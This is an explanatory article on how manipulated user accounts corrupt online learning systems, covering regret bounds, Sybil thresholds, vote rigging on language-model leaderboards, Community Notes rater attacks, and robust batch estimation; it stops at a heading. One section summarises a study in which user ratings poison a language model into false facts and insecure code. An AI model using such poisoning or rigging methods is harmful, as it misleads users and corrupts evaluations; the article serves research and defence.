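# Manipulated user populations in online learning systems, and how far individual users can be protected

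## What is a contaminated user population, and how is the harm to users measured?

A contaminated user population is a set of accounts that a learning system both serves and learns from, where some of the accounts belong to people trying to make the system learn something false. Recommenders, rating schemes and marketplaces all face the problem, because they collect reports from every user and use what they learned to decide what each user sees next. The theory used here is online learning, the part of machine learning that studies systems which decide, find out how the decision went, and decide again. ("Online" refers to the running sequence of decisions. It has nothing to do with the internet.)

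*Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, Paul Christiano's 2017 doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, describes a marketplace that recommends merchants to a million users. Users review their purchases, and the system shifts its recommendations toward merchants with good reviews. If a dishonest merchant pays for good reviews, the system starts to recommend that merchant. This counts as success by the system's own measure, because the reviews are excellent. Christiano uses this case to argue that traditional learning algorithms give honest users almost no guarantee. Real services look for signs of manipulation, such as the wording of a review or the age of an account, but a manipulator can build a convincing account. Christiano therefore looks for bounds that hold even against manipulators who know everything about the system and act together.

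### The protocol

The system makes its decisions in rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. A user arrives, and the system knows which account it is.
2. Each of M strategies proposes a merchant.
3. The system recommends one merchant.
4. The user reports a loss, a number from 0 (the purchase went perfectly) to 1 (it could not have gone worse).

A strategy is a fixed rule for choosing, such as "the cheapest merchant with at least a hundred reviews". The merchant it picks changes from search to search. Researchers call strategies "experts", which is slightly misleading because a strategy may be just a one-line sorting rule. Honest users report the loss they actually had, while manipulators may report any number.

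In step 4, the system learns how every option would have done under full feedback, but only how the chosen option did under partial feedback. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) assumes full feedback. Each user sees the losses of all the strategies and can post them on a public bulletin board, where a dishonest user may post anything. Full feedback is unrealistic for merchants, since nobody knows how a purchase they didn't make would have gone, but it is the simplest case, and the calculations below assume it.

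The number of decisions the system makes for each user is the interaction budget, k. With N users there are T = kN rounds. Let the marketplace have N = 1,000,000 users who each buy 20 times, so k = 20 and T is 20 million. (Real users don't all turn up equally often. That will matter shortly.)

### What one user can learn alone

Even when a system serves a single person and there are no manipulators, it can't guarantee zero loss, because every strategy may be bad. The usual target is low regret, where regret is the system's loss minus the loss of the best single strategy in hindsight.

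The standard way to get low regret is the multiplicative weights method, which researchers in several fields discovered independently. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) surveys it across those fields. Every strategy starts with weight 1. In each round, the system picks a strategy at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Then it multiplies each strategy's weight by (1 − η × loss), where η is a learning rate of at most 1/2. Strategies that did well gain weight relative to the rest.

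Here are three rounds with three strategies, A, B and C, and η = 1/2:

| Round | Weights before (A, B, C) | Chance of picking each | Losses | Expected loss | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.29 | 1, 0.25, 0.25 |

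The system's total expected loss is 1.20. Strategy A lost nothing, so the regret is also 1.20. In round 4, the system would follow A with probability 2/3.

Why does this work in general? Look at the sum of all the weights, which starts at M. In a round where the system's expected loss is p, the update multiplies that sum by exactly 1 − ηp, which is at most e^(−ηp). So if the system's expected losses over k rounds total L, the sum of weights ends at no more than M·e^(−ηL). But the sum can't be smaller than the weight of the best strategy by itself, and if that strategy lost L* in total, its weight is at least (1 − η)^L*. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

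$$L \;\le\; (1+\eta)\,L^{*} + \frac{\ln M}{\eta}.$$

Since L* is at most k, the regret is at most ηk + (ln M)/η. Setting η = √(ln M / k) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes 2√(k ln M). η must be at most 1/2, which requires k ≥ 4 ln M. The derivation doesn't depend on where the losses come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them with full knowledge of the weights.

A regret of order √(k ln M) grows more slowly than k, so the regret per decision shrinks toward zero, but slowly. Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 strategies, so that ln M is about 6.9. A user who makes 1,000 purchases has a regret of at most 166, or 0.17 per purchase. A user who makes 20 purchases has no guarantee, because the formula gives a limit of 23.5 and nobody can lose more than 20 in 20 purchases.

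This is why systems pool users' reports. If the marketplace treats all its users' reports as if one person had made them, and everyone is honest, the same formula applied to 20 million rounds gives a total regret of about 23,500. Divided among a million users, that is 0.024 each over all 20 purchases. In Christiano's general form of the comparison, users who learn alone each have regret of order √(k ln M), while n users who know one another to be trustworthy and share everything each have regret of order √(k ln M / n). This gain depends entirely on the reports being true, because the update rule multiplies by whatever number it receives.

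### Whose loss counts

Let some of the accounts now belong to manipulators, and write β for their share of all accounts. At β = 1% the marketplace has 10,000 manipulators and 990,000 honest users. The system doesn't know which are which. Call the set of honest users H. The harm to them is the regret of H:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(H) \;=\; \sum_{t\,:\,u_t\in H} \ell_t(a_t) \;-\; \min_{x}\sum_{t\,:\,u_t\in H} \ell_t(x)$$

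Here $u_t$ is the user who arrives in round t, $a_t$ is the system's choice, $\ell_t(a_t)$ is the loss from that choice, and $\ell_t(x)$ is the loss that strategy x would have caused. Both sums include only rounds with an honest user, so losses in manipulators' rounds don't count.

The benchmark is a single strategy for all of H, so low regret means little if that strategy is poor. If half the honest users want cheap goods and the other half want fast delivery, the best single strategy may serve both halves badly. Christiano's bounds reduce this problem because they hold for every subset of the users at the same time. The mathematics does not mark any user as honest, so H can be the truthful users or a smaller set of users whose tastes happen to agree. For that smaller set, a sincere user with opposite tastes is much the same problem as a liar.

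Low regret on the total loss that all users report does not guarantee low regret for the honest users, H. The total is a more obvious target, since the system can observe it and multiplicative weights keeps the corresponding regret low. But for any strategy x, the regret of H against x equals the regret of all users against x minus the regret of the manipulators against x. A manipulator can make its own regret as low as −1 per round by reporting a loss of 0 for whatever the system chose and a loss of 1 for x. So even if the system achieves a total regret of exactly zero, the honest users' regret can be as large as the number of rounds in which manipulators take part.

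If 10,000 manipulators write 20 reviews each, they produce 200,000 false reports, or about 0.2 per honest user over 20 purchases, which is perhaps tolerable for the marketplace. But nothing limits a manipulator to 20 reviews. If each one writes 2,000, there are 20 million false reports against 19.8 million honest ones, and total regret can be zero even if every honest user gets the worst outcome on every purchase. The guarantee on total regret still holds, but it no longer protects honest users. Bounding the regret of H directly avoids this problem, but adds some regret because the members of H are unknown. In the simplest setting, this additional regret averages roughly √(kβ) per user for Christiano's algorithms.

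### Corrupted records, rounds and users

In that last example, manipulators hold 1% of the accounts and write more than half of the reviews, so the level of contamination depends on whether one counts accounts or reviews. Theorists have counted different things, and a theorem about one kind of corruption often fails for another.

The oldest kind of contamination is corruption of records, in which an adversary replaces some fraction of the pooled reviews, regardless of who sent them. This sets a lower limit on the error. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit for estimating a probability distribution, such as the proportions of a merchant's orders that arrive on time, late or never. It measures error in total variation distance, the largest gap between the estimated and true probability of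 any event. If an adversary controls 1% of the records and the system ignores who sent them, the error can't in general fall below about 1%, however many records the system collects.

False reports can also corrupt a share of the rounds, regardless of whose account is active, so an honest user may be truthful on Monday and have their session hijacked on Tuesday. This differs from a fixed dataset with bad records because the system has to act in every round, and a false report can respond to everything the system has done so far. The share of bad rounds and the share of bad accounts are separate quantities. One of the bounds in Christiano's 2016 paper assumes that honest users make up a certain share of the accounts and also appear in that same share of the rounds. A manipulator who logs in a hundred times a day violates the second assumption even if the first holds.

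The third kind is corruption of users, where the adversary controls a fraction of the accounts and everything they send. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) introduced a simple version of it. The paper's example is a phone keyboard that learns corrections from millions of people's typing, while a small group tries to plant embarrassing ones. In the model, each user sends a batch of at least k samples. A fraction β of the batches may contain anything, and the adversary may choose their contents after seeing all the honest batches.

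For the same number of false records, corrupted users are easier to withstand than corrupted records, because the false records are grouped by user. Kamath and colleagues put the best achievable error at order β/√k when a fraction β of users is corrupted and the system keeps each user's k samples together, compared with order β when it doesn't. At β = 1% and k = 20, that is about 0.2% rather than 1%, up to a constant factor. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) note in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* that with one sample per user, the problem becomes ordinary record corruption and an error of order β is unavoidable.

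The batch results concern the error of an estimate made once all the data is in. Christiano's results concern users' losses during learning, which are closer to what people ordinarily call harm. In both, the unit of corruption is the account. For Christiano's algorithms, the bound on these losses depends on the number of malicious users and not on the amount of malicious data, so the manipulators with 2,000 reviews each raise it no more than the same number with 20 each. The manipulator share β is therefore a fraction of accounts, not of reviews.

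### Symbols in the sources

The same letters mean different things in different papers, sometimes opposite things.

| Source | Manipulator share β | Interaction budget k | Users N | Strategies M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, dissertation | α | k | N or \|𝒰\| | \|𝒳\| |
| Christiano, 2016 paper | 1 − α | k = T/N | N | M |
| Qiao and Valiant | ε | k | m | none |
| Chen and colleagues | ε | k | m | none |
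| Kamath and colleagues | η | m | n | none |
| Arora and colleagues | none | T | one user | n |

The easiest symbol to misread is α, which is the share of manipulators in Christiano's dissertation but the share of honest users in the 2016 paper. A term log(1/α) in that paper therefore means log(1/(1 − β)) when β is the manipulator share. The dissertation also sometimes uses k for the number of connections each user has in a social graph. Arora and colleagues and the dissertation use η for a learning rate, but Qiao and Valiant use it for the maximum distance between an honest source's distribution and the one the system is trying to learn. Kamath and colleagues use β for the probability that their algorithm fails.

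Christiano and Arora and colleagues also let losses range from −1 to 1 in the full-feedback case. Rescaling them to between 0 and 1 changes the constants in the bounds but not their order.

### Guarantees for the group and for the individual

The regret of H is a sum over all honest users, so a bound on it is a group guarantee. An individual guarantee would bound the regret of each honest user separately, over that user's own k rounds.

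The difference is large in practice. Suppose the marketplace proves that its 990,000 honest users have an average regret of at most 0.5 over their 20 purchases. Their total regret could then be as high as 495,000. It would reach that total if 24,750 users got the worst possible merchant all 20 times, when the benchmark strategy would have served them perfectly, and everyone else had no regret. Even more users could be harmed this badly, because users who do better than the benchmark have negative regret, which offsets the regret of others in the sum. Christiano's bounds cover every subset of users, including a single user, but they guarantee a single user no more than that user could have had by learning alone.

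## How can a minority of accounts make the system wrong for most users?

A minority can outweigh the majority because pooling averages the losses that users report, and honest users usually report only small differences between strategies. Suppose the marketplace has two strategies. Honest users lose 0.4 per purchase on average with strategy A and 0.5 with strategy B, so A is better by 0.1. A manipulator who wants the system to choose B reports a loss of 1 for A and 0 for B, a difference of 1 in the other direction. Each false report cancels ten honest ones, so B has the lower average loss once manipulators make up more than 1/11 of users, or about 9%.

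### The threshold

With a manipulator share of β, the average reported losses are

$$\text{A: } 0.4(1-\beta)+\beta \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.5(1-\beta)$$

B has the lower average when β > 0.1(1 − β), which again gives β > 1/11. At β = 10%, the averages are 0.46 for A and 0.45 for B. The system therefore recommends B's merchants to all one million accounts, including the 900,000 honest users whom A would have served better.

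Multiplicative weights makes this switch gradually. With M = 2 strategies, T = 20 million rounds and a learning rate of √(ln M / T), the system is picking B 99% of the time after about 2.5 million rounds. By then the average user has made two or three of their 20 purchases.

All of this assumes that everyone reports equally often. If each manipulator reports ten times as often as an honest user, one manipulator cancels a hundred honest users, and the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%. In general, let g be the gap in quality between the two strategies and let r be the number of reports a manipulator sends for each report from an honest user. Pooling then picks the worse strategy when

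$$\beta \;>\; \frac{g}{r+g}$$

and for equally active users the threshold is g/(1 + g).

| Quality gap g | Threshold, equal activity | Manipulators 10 times as active | Manipulators 100 times as active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | 2.9% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

When the gap is 1, its largest possible value, the threshold is one half, so manipulators need a majority. For any smaller gap, a minority of equally active accounts is enough.

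But when the gap g is small, so is the harm, because users whom the system moves from A to B lose only g per purchase. If manipulators are 1% of accounts and no more active than other users, they can impose a strategy at most about 0.01 worse, so each honest user loses about 0.2 over 20 purchases. Manipulators can exceed this limit by reporting more often. If they report a hundred times as often, they need only 0.1% of the accounts to impose a strategy that is 0.1 worse, and each honest user loses 2 over the same 20 purchases. Christiano notes more generally that naive pooling is open to manipulation even as the manipulators' share shrinks toward zero.

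(The limits on what a user may report are a protection in themselves. A single report can shift the comparison by at most 1 because losses run from 0 to 1. If users could type in any number, one account would be enough.)

### Good records and many accounts

Few operators would leave a system this exposed. They could give more weight to accounts with a good record and limit how many reports each account can send, but manipulators can get around both measures.

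Giving more weight to accounts with a good record can make the attack easier. Suppose the marketplace counts a report five times if the account's earlier reviews agreed with other people's. A manipulator can review honestly for a few months, earn the extra weight and then lie. Weight has the same effect as activity in the formula. If every manipulator earns the fivefold weight and the average honest user has a weight of 1, the threshold for a gap of 0.1 drops from 9% to about 2%. The manipulator can also keep the good record after starting to lie. Someone paid to promote one merchant can review all the others truthfully, and may lie only once in fifty reviews.

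A limit on reports per account works better, up to a point. If no account can send more than 20 reviews, the threshold goes back to 1/11, and 10,000 manipulators are far too few to overturn a gap of 0.1 against 990,000 honest users. They would need just over 99,000 accounts. But one person can open many accounts, known as Sybil accounts, so the question becomes what an account costs. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, write the cost of an attack that needs n actions as

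$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + n\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}$$

where m is the number of actions the system allows per account. Without a limit, one account is enough and the first term almost vanishes. With a tight limit, the price of accounts dominates. Requiring a phone number or a login raises that price, though it also puts off some honest users.

Splitting the work across accounts also makes manipulators harder to spot, because each account sends too few reports to look unusual. It also weakens the theory's guarantees, because a bound that depends on the number of malicious accounts gets looser with each account the manipulator buys.

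### Vote rigging on model leaderboards

Public leaderboards for language models resemble the pooled marketplace, since they give every vote the same weight. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site fits one score per model to all the votes using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model A beats model B is

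$$\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores.

The models' names stay hidden until the visitor has voted, so a manipulator has to identify the model behind each answer, but this isn't very hard. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words in the answers, and with well-chosen questions these recognised a target model more than 95% of the time.

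They then simulated the attack offline, using 1.7 million real votes from the site's history. Raising one of the top five models by one place took between 322 and 1,236 false votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Those 3,127 votes are less than 0.2% of all the votes, but about 6.6% of the 47,703 votes that involved that model. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. For example, the last of 129 models rose four places with 381 false votes.

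These attackers voted only when the target model came up, which is rare on a site with so many models, so the 3,127 votes took 206,000 questions. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other questions too. Because the site fits all the scores together, a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. For instance, if a close rival loses to a third model, the rival's score falls and the target may overtake it.

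In their simulation, also on about 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 rigged votes lifted the target by about 4 places on average when the attacker voted only in contests that included the target, and by about 10 when it voted in every contest. Both figures assume that the attacker knew every model's identity. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where a classifier had to guess the identities, the better version of the attack lifted the target by about 5 places. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place.

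A small share of votes can change a leaderboard because neighbouring models are often almost equally good, and under the threshold formula a tiny quality gap takes only a tiny share to overturn. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation, using simulations on more than 100,000 public LMArena votes covering 55 models. Moving a model two or three places took less than 2% of the votes, and an extra 10% moved some models by as many as 20 places. The best predictor of how easily false votes could move a model was the number of rivals with scores just above it.

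The number of rigged votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, as expected if the effect depends on the share of votes that are rigged. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. Rigging that many is harder, but a larger leaderboard gets no protection beyond this proportional increase.

One attack that Fleisig and colleagues simulated needs no false votes. Models are better at some kinds of question than others, so manipulators can ask only the kind that suits the model they want to promote, then vote sincerely. The simulation added copies of real contests in a single language. A model called Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place on extra questions in Hungarian. A filter for dishonest votes would not detect this, because every vote is honest and only the mix of questions has changed. The marketplace equivalent is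 a reviewer who buys from the favoured merchant only the products it does well.

All three studies ran simulations on past votes, not on a live ranking. In a note in Huang and colleagues' paper, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is weak evidence that there were none, since a careful attack is hard to detect. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, and was adding a login.

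Fleisig and colleagues point to an observed case outside computing. Kiribati has used the Borda count, a scoring rule that the Bradley–Terry model implicitly follows, in some elections. In a 2002 study of Pacific elections, Benjamin Reilly found that insincere voting and the nomination of extra candidates both happened there and both worked.

### Coordinated raters in Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is a harder target because volume alone achieves little. Users write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system models the rating that user u gives to note n as

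$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how lenient the rater is. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political left and right, and $i_n$ is the support for the note that viewpoints can't explain. X's basic rule is to publish a note if $i_n$ exceeds 0.40, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree. If a thousand like-minded raters praise a note, the term $f_u f_n$ accounts for most of their praise and $i_n$ stays low.

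The system is vulnerable because it infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, which a manipulator can choose. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming Consensus*, using a simulation on X's real rating data. They gave each of 100 invented accounts a history of 100 ratings, designed to make the accounts appear to hold different views. The accounts spanned −0.4 to 0.4 on the viewpoint scale, which covers much of the range of real users. If such accounts all praise the same note, the formula counts this as agreement between people with opposing views. This is another case of the good-record problem, except that the useful record here is one of varied opinions.

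Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings would push a recent note over the publication threshold. Among notes with a score below the median, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten. That figure assumes the false accounts can take any position on the viewpoint scale, and it falls to 7.0% if they can take only the positions that the invented accounts reached. As on the leaderboards, small gaps were easier to close, and none of the notes that the system had scored as clearly unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings. The estimated cost was about $30 per note, almost all of it for ten accounts with verified phone numbers at $3 a month each.

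They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, so a manipulator can help a note while appearing to oppose it. With the raters' positions held fixed, the system in effect fits a straight line to a graph with viewpoint on the horizontal axis and rating on the vertical axis. The note's score depends on the line's height at viewpoint zero. Suppose all the existing raters sit near −0.5 and like the note. A new rater at −1 who dislikes it pulls down the left end of the line, tilting it so that its height at zero rises.

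These results apply only to the core formula. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes together, and it checks scores without its most active raters. As a result of the study, X added a check that recomputes a note's score using only ratings from people it had asked to rate, and blocks publication if the two scores differ too much. Manipulators can't choose when X will ask them. If X asked 1% of users about each note, they would need about a hundred times as many accounts. (Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, which gives them a close knowledge of the system and also an interest in its reputation.)

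In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. They set the true quality of each note themselves, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes exactly. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down helpful notes, without any coordination, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes and none of the helpful ones.

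Raters who targeted only the notes on one side of the viewpoint scale could suppress all the helpful notes on that side if they made up about 20% of raters. Notes on the other side were unaffected, so half the users might see nothing wrong. The required share also depends on how polarised the honest raters are and whether they prefer to rate their own side's notes or the other side's. Across different combinations of these factors, 5% to 19% was enough to suppress nine in ten of the targeted helpful notes.

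The breakdown is sudden because the filter meant to prevent it relies on the algorithm's own verdicts on the notes. It discards raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match those verdicts. While manipulators are few, the verdicts are mostly right and the filter removes most of those who lie consistently. At around 12%, the manipulators begin to shift the verdicts, so their ratings match and the filter stops removing them. Any trust score that compares accounts with a consensus has this problem, because the accounts help form that consensus.

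Some of the errors occur without manipulation. Truong and colleagues found that 30–40% of helpful notes went unpublished even in their baseline, where all raters were honest and unpolarised. Their simulation also simplifies raters by using the same one-dimensional model of opinion as the algorithm, so the 12% figure is not a measured property of X.

The two studies imply very different numbers of accounts. X's public data from June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, so 12% is about 138,000 accounts. Selvam and colleagues needed fewer than ten for some notes. A manipulator who cares about a single note only has to outweigh the people who rate that note.

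### User feedback that changes a language model

Companies that run language models also collect ratings from ordinary users, usually as a thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, and some use them to retrain the model, which then goes to everyone. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could plant false information through such ratings. The user could write prompts and rate the answers, but could not write the answers or access the training system.

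This was a laboratory test on open models. The main results come from Zephyr-7B-beta, a small model with about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers cross-checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B. Training used 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% from the manipulator and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, makes answers with a thumbs up more likely and answers with a thumbs down less likely.

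The model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and between 51% and 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. With fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so an operator who checked only overall quality would probably have missed the damage.

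The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the same amount of feedback, it did not repeat the false facts, and when the manipulator supplied 5,000 of 10,000 pieces of feedback, false claims appeared in only 16% of the answers. Getting the model to write insecure code was easier. After the original 2,000 pieces of feedback, 60% of its open-ended solutions contained a particular security flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

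The effect also depends on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect was 11% in the forced choice and 5% in open answers. The paper describes this as comparable to KTO, but the numbers are far lower. The researchers also didn't test any commercial product, where the operator may filter feedback before using it. The experiments show that ordinary ratings can introduce false information into a model, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

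The fake news result seems to contradict the threshold calculation, because the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings and hardly on their share. A hundred malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced the false answer 73% of the time. But on the leaderboards, attackers needed more false votes as the total number of votes grew.

Hillel and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary feedback on other subjects doesn't counteract the false claim, because someone who rates a recipe or a poem gives no opinion on the stock market. If so, the threshold still applies, but β must be the manipulators' share of the reports relevant to the same question. For an invented animal that no honest user has asked about, this share is 100%, however many honest users the system has.

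## Why do more interactions per user help when more users do not?

A larger user base brings in manipulators along with honest users, so the error manipulators can cause stays the same if their share β does. More interactions per user help because they make honest accounts look more alike. If honest customers of the same merchant each file one report, one might say "late" and another "on time". After a hundred reports each, they will have reported similar numbers of late deliveries, and an account that reports a very different number stands out.

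In the simplest case, the marketplace makes no recommendations and estimates only one number, such as how often a merchant delivers late. Every user reports on k orders from that merchant.

### Two late rates that look the same

Suppose k = 1, β = 10%, and the merchant is late with 44.4% of orders. Honest users are 90% of accounts, so their "late" reports make up 40% of all reports. If every manipulator also reports "late", the total comes to 50%.

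Now suppose the merchant is late with 55.6% of orders. Honest "late" reports make up 50% of all reports, and if every manipulator reports "on time", the overall share of "late" reports is still 50%. The system receives the same data in both cases, so its safest estimate is 50%, which is 5.6 percentage points off whichever case is true. Another million users would confirm the 50% share without showing which case is true.

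With k = 100 this attack fails, because almost all honest users would report between 30 and 70 late orders, while a tenth of the accounts would report either 100 or none. Manipulators therefore have to send reports that honest users could plausibly have sent, which limits how far apart the two late rates can be.

The limit depends on how differently an honest user would report under the two late rates. Each rate gives a distribution for the number of late orders out of k. Let V be the total variation distance between these distributions (the largest gap in any event's probability). To make the two cases look the same, manipulators must supply the reports that would have been more common under the other rate. Honest users are a share 1 − β of the accounts, so the missing reports are a share (1 − β)V of the total, and manipulators can supply at most β. They can therefore succeed exactly when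 V is at most β/(1 − β).

How fast does V grow with k? For late rates near one half, the number of late orders has a standard deviation of about √k/2. Raising the late rate by δ raises the average number by kδ, which is 2δ√k standard deviations. Two bell curves that lie a small number z of standard deviations apart have a total variation distance of about 0.4z, so V is about 0.8δ√k. Setting this equal to β/(1 − β) gives the largest difference that manipulators can hide:

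$$\delta \;\approx\; \frac{1.25\,\beta}{(1-\beta)\sqrt{k}}$$

The safest estimate is halfway between the two rates, so whatever the system estimates, it is wrong by at least δ/2 in one of the cases. This error is of order β/√k, and it remains however many users join because the calculation does not involve the number of users.

| Reports per user, k | Unavoidable error at β = 10% | Unavoidable error at β = 1% |
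|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 points | 0.51 points |
| 20 | 1.6 points | 0.14 points |
| 100 | 0.70 points | 0.06 points |
| 1,000 | 0.22 points | 0.02 points |

At β = 10% and k = 100, the two rates are 49.3% and 50.7%. If the true rate is 49.3%, each manipulator reports at least 51 late orders, and about 56 on average. Roughly one honest user in ten also reports 56 or more, so no single account looks suspicious. With enough users, the system could detect that manipulators were present because the counts would be slightly too spread out, with a standard deviation of about 5.3 orders instead of 5. But the spread is the same at both rates, so the system could not determine from it which way the manipulators were pushing.

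### The general limit

Qiao and Valiant proved a limit of this kind for any number of possible outcomes, such as on time, late, damaged or never. Even with infinitely many users, no algorithm can guarantee a total variation error below β/(2√(2k)) with probability above one half. At β = 10% and k = 100, this bound is 0.35 percentage points, half the figure in the table, because their proof uses a simpler and looser inequality for V.

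They also gave a method that reaches an error of order β/√k when β is below 1/900. With D possible outcomes, it needs on the order of (D + k)/β² users. The method separately estimates the probability of each of the 2^D possible sets of outcomes, which is infeasible when D is large, as it is for the words people type on a phone.

Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, gave an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially. They proved that it works for β up to 0.4, with an error of order

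$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{Nk}} \;+\; \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{k}}$$

where N is the number of users. The term with N in it is ordinary sampling error, and the other is the manipulators' effect. More interactions shrink both, but more users shrink only the sampling error. If one ignores constants and the logarithm, the two terms are equal when N = D/β². For two outcomes and β = 1%, that is 20,000 users, so a marketplace with a million users passed the point where new ones help much long ago.

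The extra factor √log(1/β) is small, about 1.5 at β = 10% and 2.1 at β = 1%, but fast algorithms may be unable to avoid it. Kamath and colleagues reached the same order of error in 2026 by a different method. They also proved that, when there are many possible outcomes, algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages can't do better in polynomial time. This class includes many standard methods, but not every possible algorithm. Kamath and colleagues' method also yields an efficient private estimator, whose output hardly changes if all of any one person's data is replaced.

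### Finding and removing the accounts that distort the estimate

Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm relies on the fact that manipulators can't do much damage while staying well hidden. For the event "late or never", honest accounts' rates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k). Manipulators who stay within a few standard deviations can shift the average only by about β/√k, and those who go further increase the spread of the rates.

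Checking the spread is hard for two reasons. First, an honest account always looks unusual on some event. Someone who makes 20 purchases with 1,000 possible outcomes, for example, leaves at least 980 outcomes empty. Second, the events with the largest spread aren't necessarily the corrupted ones, because honest accounts differ more on an event with a probability of one half than on a rare one.

The algorithm therefore compares two variances. One is the observed variance of the accounts' rates. The other is r(1 − r)/k, the variance that chance alone would produce if everyone shared the average rate r. Without manipulators, the two nearly agree. In the failed attack above, where k = 100 and a tenth of the accounts reported 100 late orders, the observed standard deviation would be about 17 points and the predicted one 5. The algorithm uses this comparison as follows:

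1. It looks for the event with the biggest difference between the two variances. Checking every event would take too long, but a known approximation method finds one with at least 56% of the largest difference.
2. If that difference is small, the algorithm stops and averages the remaining accounts.
3. Otherwise it scores each account on that event. The score is zero if the account's rate is near the median, and the squared distance from the median if not.
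4. It deletes accounts at random, with probability proportional to their scores, until the total score falls below a threshold. Then it returns to step 1.

The threshold is 20 times the highest total score the honest accounts are likely to have, so each deletion removes a manipulator with a probability of at least 95%. With high probability, the whole process removes no more than a fraction β/6 of the honest accounts. Some manipulators survive, but they are too close to the honest accounts to move the average much.

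The proven guarantee is very loose, because it multiplies β√(log(1/β)/k) by 100. At β = 10% and k = 100, the bound is about 1.5, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. In Jain and Orlitsky's simulations, the algorithm did far better than this bound. With 1,000 samples per user and β = 40%, it was nearly as accurate as an oracle given the list of false accounts, and it ran in a fraction of a second on a laptop. It still worked well at β = 49%. As the number of users grew, the oracle's error kept falling while the algorithm's levelled off, which is consistent with the limit.

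Jain and Orlitsky simulated only the attacks they thought of. Of those, moderate lies did the most damage, because the algorithm easily detected reports far from the truth, and reports close to the truth did little harm.

### Uneven activity and extreme values

Most real users supply few reports. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) studies the harder case where most batches may be bad and the system returns a list of candidate answers. It gives the example of a film recommender whose users each rate only a few films. But some users are far more active than others, which can help.

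Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026) studied how well a system can estimate an average when users supply different amounts of data in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*. For data that follows a bell curve, they found that the most informative group of users determines the best achievable error, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose 990,000 marketplace users supply 20 reports each and 10,000 supply 200 each, with β = 1% in both groups. The active group supplies only 9% of the reports, but an estimate from that group alone has about a third of the error of an estimate from everyone else, ignoring constants.

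The model assumes that every batch is equally likely to be false, whatever its size, but real manipulators can choose how active to be. If all 10,000 of the marketplace's manipulators joined the active group, they would outnumber its honest members. The operator of a system that relies on its heaviest users therefore needs some reason to believe that manipulators are not concentrated among them.

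Ng and colleagues also found that the unavoidable error is larger when honest reports can include extreme values. If the reports have bounded variance but are otherwise unrestricted, the error rises from order β/√k to order √(β/k). At β = 1% and k = 100, that is 0.01 standard deviations instead of 0.001.

Suppose a rare payout of √(k/β) standard deviations occurs in a fraction β/k of orders. It adds √(β/k) standard deviations to the average but appears in only about a fraction β of honest accounts, so manipulators can fake it if it doesn't exist. Losses between 0 and 1 can't be this extreme, so the problem affects systems that average quantities such as refunds.

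### Learning a rule from many sources

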